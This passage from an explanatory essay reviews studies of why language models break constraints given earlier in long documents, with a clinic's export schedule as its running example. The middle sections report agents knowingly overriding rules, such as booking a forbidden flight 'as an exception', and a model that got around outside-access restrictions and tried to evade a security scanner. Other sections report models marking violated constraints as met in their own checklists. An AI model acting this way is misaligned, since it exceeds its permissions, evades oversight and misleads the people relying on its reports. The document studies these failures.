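Both judges used the same scoring guide, but GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Opus. This changed the rates greatly because 84.5% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4, and the measure counts a 3 as a failure and a 4 as a success. Of the runs counted as knows-but-violates, 91% scored a 3 with Opus as the judge, and about two thirds did with GPT-5.4. A 3 means that the proposal stretches a constraint or handles it ambiguously but breaks none, so the judges found no outright breach in most of the counted cases.

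People were stricter than the model judge. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated proposals without knowing which model had written them, and three volunteers rated each proposal. In the 486 checks that both the volunteers and the judge made, the volunteers found 27 outright violations and the judge found none. Part of the gap may be because the judge, unlike the volunteers, read the closing checklists in which the models claimed to have met the constraints. The volunteers also differed a lot from one another. In one set of 55 proposals, the strictest flagged 86 violations and the most lenient flagged 31.

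One of Kruthof's examples shows how hard the grading can be. A brief on measles outbreaks excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put the limit at 1,000 in its first proposal and kept that number to the end, when it marked the constraint as met in its checklist. In the recall tests, it restated the limit as 1,000 after the second and fourth turns but gave the correct figure of 10,000 in the last test. Opus scored the proposal 3 when judging it as a whole, but marked this constraint as violated when checking the constraints one by one.

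In that example the mistake was there before the user applied any pressure, and this was common. Judges scored 33% of the proposals written in response to a single request below 4. Pressure made the problem worse, raising that share to 53%. This increase is the study's best-supported result. Both judges' average scores fell by about a third of a point, and among the proposals that people rated, the share with at least one outright violation rose from 2 of 26 to 15 of 41.

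The type of constraint also mattered. Under pressure, the models fell short on 26% of resource limits, such as budgets, but on only 3% of duration limits, the type most like the clinic's licence date. These figures are rough, because the 26% comes from just seven constraints and a model sorted the constraints into types. The licence date also differs from all of these constraints because the briefs label their hard constraints as such, while the clinic's plan mentions the licence in passing.

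The clinic's manager can avoid most of these problems of judgement because she only has to check whether the export finishes by 30 June. She should still decide in advance how to count a schedule that says "export: late June or early July".

### Reminders and checklists

Going back over the brief at checkpoints helped only some of the models. Qwen's rate fell from 55% to 36%. Sonnet's fell from 99% to 87% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and from 26 of 26 runs to 11 of 20 among those whose final proposal wasn't cut off by a length limit. Llama, Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro hardly changed. If the models had simply lost track of the brief, the checkpoints should have helped all of them.

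Kruthof also tried a more specific reminder, in which a second model checked the proposal after each turn and named any constraint the proposal clearly violated. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76% to 50%, but the rates for Sonnet, Llama and Qwen didn't change measurably. A reminder is therefore worth testing on the model you're using, but a good result with one model is weak evidence that it will help another.

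Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a judge found that a proposal stretched or violated a constraint, and the model's own final checklist never marked the constraint as broken. The checklist included the constraint in 229 cases, marking it as met in 223 and giving no verdict in the other six. So if the clinic's schedule ends with "all deadlines in the plan respected", the manager can't rely on that statement to know whether the schedule respects the export date.

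### Information that the model holds but doesn't use

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for the same gap inside the model. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, they gave small open models the two tasks from the 2023 "lost in the middle" experiment, one with 100 pairs of identifiers and the other with 30 documents.

The researchers took the vector of the last token at each layer and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from it where the needed pair or document stood. For a vector *x*, the probe gives position *j* the probability

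$$p(j\mid x)=\frac{e^{w_j\cdot x+b_j}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot x+b_k}}$$

where training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b_j$ for each position. If the probe picks the right position for texts it hasn't seen before, the vector must contain information about that position.

For the list of pairs, the probe at the best layer was nearly perfect, even when the model's answer was wrong. For the documents, it was also more accurate than the model. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell". They also found that the model's answers tended to be worse when the information was clearest in a later layer, and that items in the middle of the text took more layers to locate.

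The comparison favors the probe, which only has to choose one position out of 100 or 30, while the model has to write out a long identifier or a correct answer. The researchers say that locating information differs from being able to use it. A probe also shows only that the vector contains the information. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the vector and see if the output changes. The experiment is mainly of historical interest now, but it made the useful early point that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model failed to locate the text.

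### Silent departures from earlier commitments

When a model breaks a constraint from earlier in a session, its record of the constraints may have become contradictory, or the record may be fine and the answer may not follow it. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) separated these two cases with 816 puzzles about schedules, seating plans and matching people to attributes. Each puzzle adds constraints, such as "Bob is not on Tuesday", over four to ten turns, and the model has to give a complete answer after each turn.

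The software kept a list of all the constraints so far. After each turn, a logic solver checked whether any answer could satisfy the whole list and whether the model's answer did. If either check failed, the model got feedback and up to two more attempts.

Depending on the model, between 98.1% and 100% of the remaining errors were answers that broke a consistent list. Qwen3-32B, for example, produced 66 contradictory lists and 3,438 such errors. Kawada calls these errors silent because software that checks only the list doesn't detect them. A user who asked for the constraints so far would get a correct summary next to an answer that breaks one of them.

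The near absence of contradictions is not very surprising, because the puzzles were built so that all their constraints could be satisfied together. The list could contradict itself only if the software recorded something wrongly. Contradictions were also rare before the last attempt. Over all attempts, the solver found 219 contradictory lists and more than 34,000 answers that conflicted with a consistent list.

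The experiment doesn't establish Kawada's conclusion that the models forget their commitments, because the prompts for the extra attempts contained the earlier constraints. Some of the errors are probably failures to solve a hard puzzle. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, got 87% of the scheduling turns right but only 36% of the seating turns, which involve more complicated relations between people.

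The extra attempts did little to fix these errors. After feedback that its answer conflicted with the list, Qwen3-8B reached a correct answer only 4% of the time, compared with 65.5% after feedback that something was missing. gpt-oss-20b reached a correct answer 33% of the time after feedback about a conflict. The feedback didn't identify the broken constraint, so more specific feedback might work better. Kawada tested only four open models, and the problems are far more formal than a clinic's plan. Even with those limits, the practical advice is to have someone compare the schedule itself with the list of conditions, because a correct list doesn't show that the schedule follows it.

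### Overlooking and overriding

A model that can restate a constraint may still break it for two different reasons. It may overlook the constraint and never apply it while doing the work, or it may override the constraint by taking it into account and going ahead anyway. The finished schedule looks the same in both cases, but if the manager can see the reasoning that came before it, she can often tell which happened.

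Here is how the 61 failures from the invented test might divide:

| What the reasoning contains | Sessions | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the licence | 44 | Overlooked |
| The licence date, but no comparison with the export date | 12 | Noticed but not applied |
| The conflict, and a reason to go ahead | 5 | Overridden |

In the last row, the reason might be that the old supplier will surely allow an extra week. Reminding the model of the date could help with the first two rows but would probably do little for the third, where the model has already taken the date into account.

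In some failures, the model seems to have overlooked the rule. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange care for patients. In 76% of runs, the agents opened a guide explaining when they needed consent, yet they still often broke the rule, and some booked care without the patient's permission. An agent that has read the general rule still has to notice that it applies to the booking it is about to make.

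*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests that a model needs some computation to apply even a simple fact. In its tests, agents moved files and had to leave locked ones alone. Without step-by-step reasoning, two small Qwen models broke the rule in 10 to 13% of attempts on files whose status was clear from the start and never changed. With reasoning, they did so in less than 2%. The errors began only after messages about other files being locked or unlocked, and those messages may have interfered with the models' use of the unchanged facts.

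In other experiments, agents usually mentioned the rule before breaking it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined 1,016 violations by persistent agents, and the rule had appeared in the agent's context in 99.1% of them. A judge looked more closely at 98 of the violations, and in 87 the agent had stated the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The agents usually cited the user's goal as their reason for going ahead. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 cases where agents recommended a supplier that the rules didn't allow, and the agent mentioned the rule in 96% of them. Sometimes the agent openly proposed an exception, and sometimes it recommended the forbidden supplier without discussing the conflict.

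In a case from *Agentic Pressure* (2026), an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tried several alternatives. Then it wrote that the trip was urgent and that it would book a flight "as an exception". According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, the agent refused to break the rule when nothing in the task suggested urgency.

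We can't estimate from these experiments how common overriding is in ordinary work, because most of them set a rule directly against the agent's goal, so the agent could hardly avoid noticing the conflict. In the clinic's plan, the licence is one sentence among 15,000 words, and if there is room for an earlier export, the model has no reason to override it. I expect overlooking to be the more common cause there, but we can only find out by reading the reasoning from the actual runs.

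Even a detailed account of an incident may leave the question open. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post results on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on the website.

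The model clearly put a lot of effort into getting past the restrictions, but that doesn't show whether it considered the Slack instruction and rejected it. OpenAI doesn't report what the model wrote about that instruction in its reasoning. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which is consistent with the model having overlooked this one. In a separate incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a security scanner, and the obvious interpretation is that it knowingly overrode that restriction.

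A model's reasoning is limited evidence of why it produced a schedule. The model can mention the licence without this affecting the schedule, and it may leave out a factor that did. But the reasoning comes before the schedule and so can influence it, unlike an explanation that the manager asks for afterwards.

### Why an apology is weak evidence

When the manager points out the mistake, the model may well apologise and say it overlooked the licence on page 17. This reply doesn't establish what caused the error, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text, from a context that now includes her complaint. If she has just mentioned the licence, the model is likely to apologise for missing it, whatever the actual cause.

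She can check this by deleting the licence sentence from the plan, asking for schedules, and picking one that puts the export on 7 July. Then she asks, "Why did you ignore the licence deadline on page 17?" If the model apologises for overlooking a deadline that wasn't there, the same apology in the real case is weak evidence of what went wrong.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected explanations of this kind from six leading models in 603 sessions. The models tried to identify a teenager's writing, and explained their mistakes after learning the right answer. Their explanations blamed the text or the set-up of the test in only four sessions. DeepSeek V4's explanations were especially self-critical, and 68 of the 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". The paper concludes that such explanations are better seen as plausible text than as a report of how the model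 reached its judgement. It didn't test whether the explanations were true, so it shows mainly how readily models produce them.

A more general reason for doubt, given in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), is that a model has no access to the internal process behind its output. That may go too far. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do in similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) also found that training can make explanations match a model's behaviour more closely, at least in simple classification tasks.

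A model's explanations can contain real information about how it tends to decide, but that doesn't make them a reliable account of why a particular schedule went wrong, especially when the question suggests the answer.

A model's promise to do better deserves the same caution. In an experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 always agreed to an instruction about how to carry out a task and never followed it. The paper also claims that a gap between words and actions is inevitable in models trained on people's preferences. Tests of six models are far from enough to establish that, but the result is a good reason to check the next schedule instead of relying on the promise.

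The manager can still use an explanation to decide what to test. If the model's explanation for putting the export on 7 July is that staff training fills the last week of June, she can delete the training from the plan and run the request another 50 times. If the export moves into June, the explanation was probably right. If it stays on 7 July, something else is keeping it there.

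## Find out what outweighs the constraint

If the model can state the licence condition but still puts the export on 7 July, another passage in the plan or a habit from training may be leading it to choose that date. The clinic's manager can look for the cause by removing passages and counting how often the export date changes.

### Why a minor detail can win

The rule about label colours matches the request, and the model can copy the colour straight into the schedule. The licence date affects the schedule only if the model connects it with the export.

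The model may also write 7 July because that date fits a familiar pattern. Suppose the plan has a preparation phase that runs to the end of June. In most projects the main work follows the preparation, and the training data probably included many schedules like that. Early July is then the most likely date unless a sentence on another page overrides the pattern.

### The removal test

With many runs of the plan with and without a passage, a removal test puts a number on the passage's salience:

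$$\text{salience}=c_{\text{with}}-c_{\text{without}}$$

The two terms are the shares of runs in which the schedule does what the passage requires, with the passage in the plan and without it. These invented results add the colour rule to the earlier example of 100 schedules:

| Passage | What the manager counts | With the passage | Without it | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, page 22 | Schedules with the right colours | 98 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 94 points |
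| Licence sentence, page 17 | Exports finished by 30 June | 33 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 3 points |

The margin of error is about 5 points for the colour rule and 13 for the licence sentence, so the licence sentence may have no influence. Before trusting that result, the manager should check that no other page repeats the licence date. She should also keep the export dates themselves. If the average date moves from 12 July to 3 July when the sentence is present, the sentence has some influence, but too little to meet the deadline.

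The test doesn't identify what outweighs the sentence. For that, she removes a suspected competitor and then tests the licence sentence again. Here are more invented results, with 100 runs for each number:

| Version of the plan | Export by 30 June, with the licence sentence | Without it | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 33 | 30 | 3 points |
| No colour rule | 35 | 31 | 4 points |
| No preparation phase | 88 | 52 | 36 points |

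Removing the colour rule changes almost nothing, so following that rule did not cause the model to miss the licence date. Removing the preparation phase raises the salience of the licence sentence from 3 points to 36, so the phase is probably what outweighs the licence date.

The last column matters more than the number of schedules that meet the deadline. If the bottom row had been 88 and 86, the model would have moved the export forward because June was free, and the licence sentence would still have had little influence. If removing any one of several unrelated instructions helps about equally, the cause may be the number of instructions.

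### Everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of competition in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using 500 short questions called Real-Life Constrained QA. Each describes an everyday situation and offers two actions, one that fits a common association and one that respects a condition in the situation. In one question, payroll scans receipts and needs only a copy, but the toll agency requires the original toll receipt for a refund. A model chose to give payroll the original.

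DeepSeek V3.2 got 36.4% of the 500 questions wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. On 211 questions, at least one model was wrong. That total overstates how common the problem is for most models, because DeepSeek missed 182 of those questions and answered only the other 29 correctly. The ranking is uncertain because a GPT model wrote the questions and a Claude model checked them.

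The paper says that the prompt states the decisive condition, but according to its construction notes, the team removed questions in which the constraint was "too explicit". Many questions therefore state a fact and leave the model to work out what it rules out. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the model has to infer that the tractor must be there. The sentence about the clinic's licence requires the same kind of inference.

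Hu and colleagues explain such errors by how often each pattern occurred in the training text. In simplified form, their main result is

$$\frac{P(\text{tempting answer})}{P(\text{right answer})}\gtrsim\frac{\pi_{\text{tempting}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}}$$

where each π is the frequency of the pattern behind that answer. If short distances go with walking ten times as often as car washes go with driving, the model favours walking by at least about ten to one. But the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two patterns, which comes close to assuming the result. The researchers also couldn't measure the frequencies, because the developers don't publish their training data. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the preference for a July export, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

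### The car-wash question

The best-known question of this type, which spread on social media in February 2026, asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly in repeated trials.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, to see what determined the answer. The measure was the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". The paper repeated the test for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car.

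A model that treated the car's presence as a condition would choose driving at every distance, so its preference would stay flat. None of the seven models behaved like that. Their preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the constraint only shifted it by a roughly constant amount δ:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

The shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. For six models it was too small to outweigh the short distance, and they began recommending driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but only because its preference for walking was weak. It scored 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, and a shift of −2.5 lowers that to −1.6, or odds of about five to one for driving.

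The manager can run a similar test by changing the end of the preparation phase to 10, 20 and then 30 June. If the model treats the licence date as a limit, it will move the export later, but not past 30 June. If the export follows the preparation phase into July, the licence date is at most one of several influences.

The same researchers built the Heuristic Override Benchmark to see how widespread the problem is. Its 500 prompts set an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against a condition that the prompt usually leaves unstated. On the 142 main questions, 14 models averaged 84%. They averaged 62% when an object had to be present, as at the car wash, and 82% to 93% on each of the other types of condition, one of which includes missed time windows. For 19 scenarios, the researchers also weakened the cue in two steps while keeping the constraint the same, and accuracy rose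 from 70% to 76% and then 84%.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports an even lower average score of 40% across eight Claude and GPT models on questions about objects that have to be present. There were only five such questions, so the exact figure means little. Turning on longer reasoning raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points but lowered their scores on some types of question.

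### Obeying a constraint that doesn't apply

A model that recommends driving for every errand will get the car-wash question right without considering the car, but it will also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card. This error, obeying a constraint that doesn't apply or no longer holds, is called over-application. In the clinic's case, the model might still squeeze the export into June and cut the preparation short even if the supplier extended the licence to 31 December and the manager corrected page 17.

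To measure this, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by one small edit. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the need for a vehicle. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the edit reversed the preferred answer. The table shows how often four of the ten models chose the action that respects the constraint.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint doesn't apply | Difference |
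|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

This difference, called selectivity, applies the removal test by changing a fact instead of removing a sentence. A model that always chose the cautious action would score 100% in the first column and have a selectivity of zero. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. The human figures slightly overstate human performance because the same judgements were used to decide which pairs to keep.

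A schedule that meets the deadline is therefore weak evidence that the model used the licence sentence. The manager can change "30 June" to "31 December" and run the request again. If the preparation phase makes July the sensible choice but the export stays in June, the cautious scheduling probably has some other cause.

### What happens when the prompt states the constraint

To find the cause of these failures, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on four matched versions of each of 100 scenarios from the Heuristic Override Benchmark. The table uses the car wash scenario to illustrate the versions and gives the unweighted average of the models' scores.

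| Version | Illustration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint applies but is unstated | Washing the car, 50 metres away | 83% |
| The constraint doesn't apply | Buying a gift card there | 73% |
| The prompt states the constraint | Washing the car, plus "The car has to be at the car wash" | 93% |
| Neutral filler | Washing the car, plus an unrelated sentence of similar length | 76% |

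Most of this study concerns constraints that a model has to supply from general knowledge. Only the version with the added statement applies directly to constraints stated in a document. Every model scored between 86% and 97% on that version, so models usually followed a clear statement next to the question. The clinic's sentence is harder to use because it is thousands of tokens away from the request and doesn't state the consequence for the export.

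The filler version tests whether any extra sentence would have helped. Adding filler lowered accuracy for all 14 models, by 7 points on average, so the content of the added statement must have made the difference. But the paper measures the benefit of stating a constraint against the filler version, which exaggerates the benefit. For Llama 4, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 13 points over the original question and by 29 points over the filler version.

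### Irrelevant sentences

The fall with neutral filler fits an earlier finding. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems to make a test called GSM-IC, and models solved fewer of them. Models have improved greatly since then, but neutral filler still lowered scores in results from May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lost 5 points and GPT-5.4 lost 10.

Models are more likely to use some irrelevant sentences than others. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) added one unnecessary statement to arithmetic problems and checked whether models used it as they reasoned step by step. On average, models were more likely to use the statement if it overlapped with the question or came first.

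The manager can therefore include paragraphs about the export in her removal tests even if they contain no date, because a passage can distract a model without contradicting the constraint.

### Looking for the constraint inside the model

Li, Krishnan and Padman also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell whether the model had received the version in which the constraint applies or the one in which it doesn't. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that both models internally represent whether the constraint applies.

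That conclusion is a little too strong, because the probe may have learned to detect differences in wording. An audit in *The Model Says Walk* found that only 4 of 100 such pairs from the benchmark were close enough in wording to count as minimal pairs. On average, the two versions differed in length by ten words.

To test whether the model uses what the vectors contain, the researchers used activation patching, which transplants a vector from one run into another:

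1. They ran the model on the version that states the constraint and saved the vector of the last token, at the layer where the probe had done best.
2. They ran it on the version that leaves the constraint unstated and replaced the same vector with the saved one.
3. They measured how much the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and the tempting answer had changed.

The gap is measured in nats, and each extra nat multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 2.7. In Qwen3-14B, the transplant widened the gap by 6.38 nats on average, equivalent to raising the odds from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap barely changed (−0.07 nats).

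When the researchers transplanted the vector into the version where the constraint doesn't apply, Qwen's gap fell by 0.84 nats. That cuts the odds of the right answer from about 5:1 to about 2:1, though the researchers treat it as a minor effect.

The patch shows that the saved vector can change Qwen's decision. It doesn't show that the constraint alone is responsible, because the vector may also contain the answer the model was about to give. In GPT-OSS-20B, the relevant information may act at another layer or through earlier tokens. Stating the constraint in words raised that model's accuracy from 77% to 94%, so it could use the information when given it as text.

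The paper calls the failure a routing problem: the model has the information but doesn't pass it on to the decision. The evidence comes from one layer in each of two small models, which is too little to establish this in general. The manager can't patch a commercial model, but she can copy the licence sentence into her request. If the export then moves into June, the model can use the condition, although copying the sentence changes both the condition's position and its prominence.

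### Prompts that make a model more cautious

Asking the model to look for hidden conditions can do more harm than good. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested ten models with four such instructions, which told them to think step by step, list the preconditions, break the goal into parts, or imagine that the obvious resource was missing. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied and fell by 42 to 48 points when it didn't.

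Under all four instructions, the models mentioned the hidden condition in most of their answers. Mentioning it usually led them to choose the cautious action, whether or not the situation called for it. The researchers conclude that the instructions make models more cautious without helping them decide when caution is needed.

The size of the fall is doubtful, though. In a related experiment, the researchers turned on the models' reasoning modes, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy without the constraint dropped from 76% to between 17% and 20%. But R1 always reasons and ignores that setting, so something else must have differed between the runs. The paper also lists an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible.

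The grading may be at fault. *The Model Says Walk* reports that a model judge told about the constraint marks nearly every correct answer as wrong in cases where the constraint is absent. A simple program scored the paper's more carefully matched pairs, and in the cases without a constraint, R1 was right 88% of the time and Opus 82%.

Those pairs still support the milder conclusion that prompts often fail to help. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original benchmark by 9 points but left it no better at telling when a constraint applied.

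If the manager adds "Check all constraints first" and the model moves the export to June, she should repeat the run with the licence extended to December. If the model still chooses June, that would suggest the instruction made it cautious without making it use page 17.

### Trained-in knowledge in long contexts

Knowledge from training can also compete with the document, and may do so more strongly as the document gets longer. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested this in *Harnessing the Unseen* (2026) with two older small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they found 300 questions that it answered consistently from memory. They then gave the model a passage that either agreed with its answer or contradicted it, and surrounded the passage with increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

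The models' answers matched the passage less often when it contradicted what the models had learned. This difference grew as the text got longer, reaching 10 points for Llama. Only the irrelevant text changed, so harder questions didn't cause the growth. Even in the longest texts, the models still usually followed the passage.

Facts in a short prompt usually outweigh competing influences. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, models had to decide which of two similar scientists a description fitted. With only the names in the prompt, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate was at most 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations of model and setting produced no errors.

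The clinic's model can't have learned a conflicting date for this licence. It may have learned that exports usually follow preparation, but the experiment with conflicting facts didn't test for such patterns. The manager can test for this one by giving the model only a list of tasks with their lengths and a start date. If the model still usually schedules the export for July, the plan's other passages aren't needed to explain the date.

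### Naming what the model must avoid

If the manager responds to the first bad schedule with "Do not put the export on 7 July", that sentence repeats the wrong date in the context and leaves out the right one. It also allows 8 July, which is just as bad.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often such instructions fail, using Qwen2.5-7B and 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer. For example, the prompt might ask for the capital of France and forbid the word "Paris". Each prompt ran 16 times with the prohibition. The failure rate depended on $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nothing prohibited it:

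$$p(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when $P_0$ was at least 0.8. The formula describes the averages well, but results for individual prompts vary widely around it. The manager's equivalent of $P_0$ is how often the export falls on 7 July when nothing in the plan or request rules it out. The more often it does, the less she should rely on a prohibition.

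Naming the forbidden word can raise its probability. Rana compared failures with successes using the model's most probable answer to each prompt. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 failures and 13% of the 1,876 successes. The model therefore still avoided the word in about 240 of the roughly 410 prompts where its probability rose. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability or left it almost unchanged, but the word was still the most probable answer.

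Attention weights couldn't distinguish failures from successes. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Failures and successes differed only in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward networks pushed more strongly towards the forbidden word in failures.

The experiment tested one small model on one-word answers, and it didn't compare the prohibition with wording that leaves the forbidden word out. So Rana's advice to avoid naming the word is reasonable but untested. The manager can test it on her own case by running the request 50 times with "Do not put the export on 7 July" and 50 times with "The export must finish by 30 June", then comparing how many exports finish in time.

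## Measure the load from other instructions, tasks and turns

Removing one passage at a time won't reveal the cause if no single passage outweighs the licence sentence. The clinic's model may be overloaded by many other instructions, a second task, or a long conversation. The manager can measure the effect of each by changing it and keeping the other two the same.

### One load at a time

| Load | What she changes | What she keeps the same |
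|---|---|---|
| Number of constraints | She adds 5, 10 and then 20 formatting instructions to the request | The length of the request, by filling the unused space with neutral text |
| Accompanying task | She asks for the schedule alone, then for the schedule and a budget | The instructions, and the schedule's place in the answer |
| Number of turns | She puts the same discussion in one message, then spreads it over 20 turns | The number of tokens between the plan and the request |

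Each version needs about 50 runs. She should start with the lightest version and add to it, because compliance with her original request is already too low to fall much further. In the invented results, the export met the deadline in 33% of runs with the licence sentence and 30% without it.

### What to expect from 20 constraints

A long list of constraints produces more failures even if no constraint on it becomes harder to follow. If a model obeys each of *k* constraints with probability *p*, and breaking one has no effect on the others, it obeys all of them with probability

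$$P(\text{all obeyed})=p^k$$

If a model follows each of 20 constraints 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all 20 in about 36% of answers (0.95^20). It will break one constraint per answer on average. A joint rate of 36% is expected from the individual rates, so it isn't a sign of overload.

To interpret a different joint rate, the manager also needs the rate for each constraint within the long list. Suppose each rate was 95% when she tested the constraints one at a time:

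| Average rate within the list of 20 | All 20 obeyed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | The failures are independent, and the list adds no difficulty |
| 90% | 12% | Each constraint has become harder to follow |
| 95% | 12% | Obeying some constraints makes it harder to obey others |
| 95% | 70% | The failures cluster in a few bad answers |

If compliance falls more steeply than the baseline, the cause can be overload or conflict between constraints. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that conflict explains an important part of the usual decline in tests with up to ten instructions. The manager can check for conflict by adding 20 instructions about fonts and headings, then replacing them with 20 about the timing of other tasks. If the export moves past 30 June only with the second set, the number of instructions isn't the problem.

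For the clinic, the licence condition's own rate matters far more than the joint rate. A schedule with one wrong label is still usable.

### How many constraints are too many?

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models to write short texts that each had to meet one to 12 constraints. There were 36 types of constraint, such as using exactly three paragraphs, including certain words or avoiding a particular letter. Software checked every constraint and rejected combinations that no text could satisfy.

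Averaged over all models, the share of individual constraints that a model obeyed followed this curve:

$$p_k=0.72\times0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint lowered the average rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met 41% of them on average but all eight in only 5.7% of texts.

The individual rate fell from 72% to 41% under load, but the joint rate alone would have hidden this. If the individual rate had stayed at 72%, the baseline would predict a joint rate of 0.72^8, or about 7%, which is close to the observed 5.7%. At 41%, the baseline predicts 0.41^8, which is less than 0.1%. The observed rate is higher partly because it averages very different models. If one model obeyed every constraint and another obeyed none, the average individual and joint rates would both be 50%, however many constraints there were.

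Vasileva found better evidence for independence by examining pairs of constraints separately for each model. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two constraints always fail together, the average was 0.067. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint on sentence count.

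Repeated attempts at a request can be correlated even when the constraints are independent of each other. The models tended to fail on the same requests each time, so taking the best of five attempts gave only about two fifths of the improvement that independent attempts would have given.

Vasileva's conclusion that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints fits only the two best models. GPT-5.5 dropped below a 50% joint rate at seven constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 at six and Gemini 3.1 Pro at four. The other 12 models dropped below it at three or fewer. The curve also has no sudden drop, so the threshold depends on the choice of 50%.

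Some failures had little to do with keeping track of constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed some requests that were possible to satisfy, and about half of those failures were refusals.

It is also uncertain which types of constraint are most affected. In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models and 30 types of constraint, Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for constraints on relations between items. In the later version, compliance with constraints on structure, such as word and paragraph counts, was among the fastest to fall, dropping twice as much per added constraint as compliance with constraints on wording.

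Other tests give very different limits. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave a small, old model, GPT-4o mini, a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replaced one word with another. It could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. This weaker model handled many more rules than the best models in Vasileva's test because each rule was simple. The measures also differ. If each of the 37 rules applied once, 95% accuracy would give an error-free text only about 15% of the time.

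*When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a study of up to ten simultaneous instructions, supports the idea that load can make individual instructions harder to follow. It attributes part of the decline in performance to certain instructions that became much harder as the list grew. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested up to 160 rules and also varied their format and place in the prompt. According to Kutomanov's review, by 80 rules almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, whatever the format. The models may still have followed most of the rules in each answer, because a model that independently obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect answer in fewer than 2% of runs.

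So the manager can't look up a safe number of constraints. She has to add instructions to her own request and see when the model starts to ignore the export date constraint.

### Long instructions for agents

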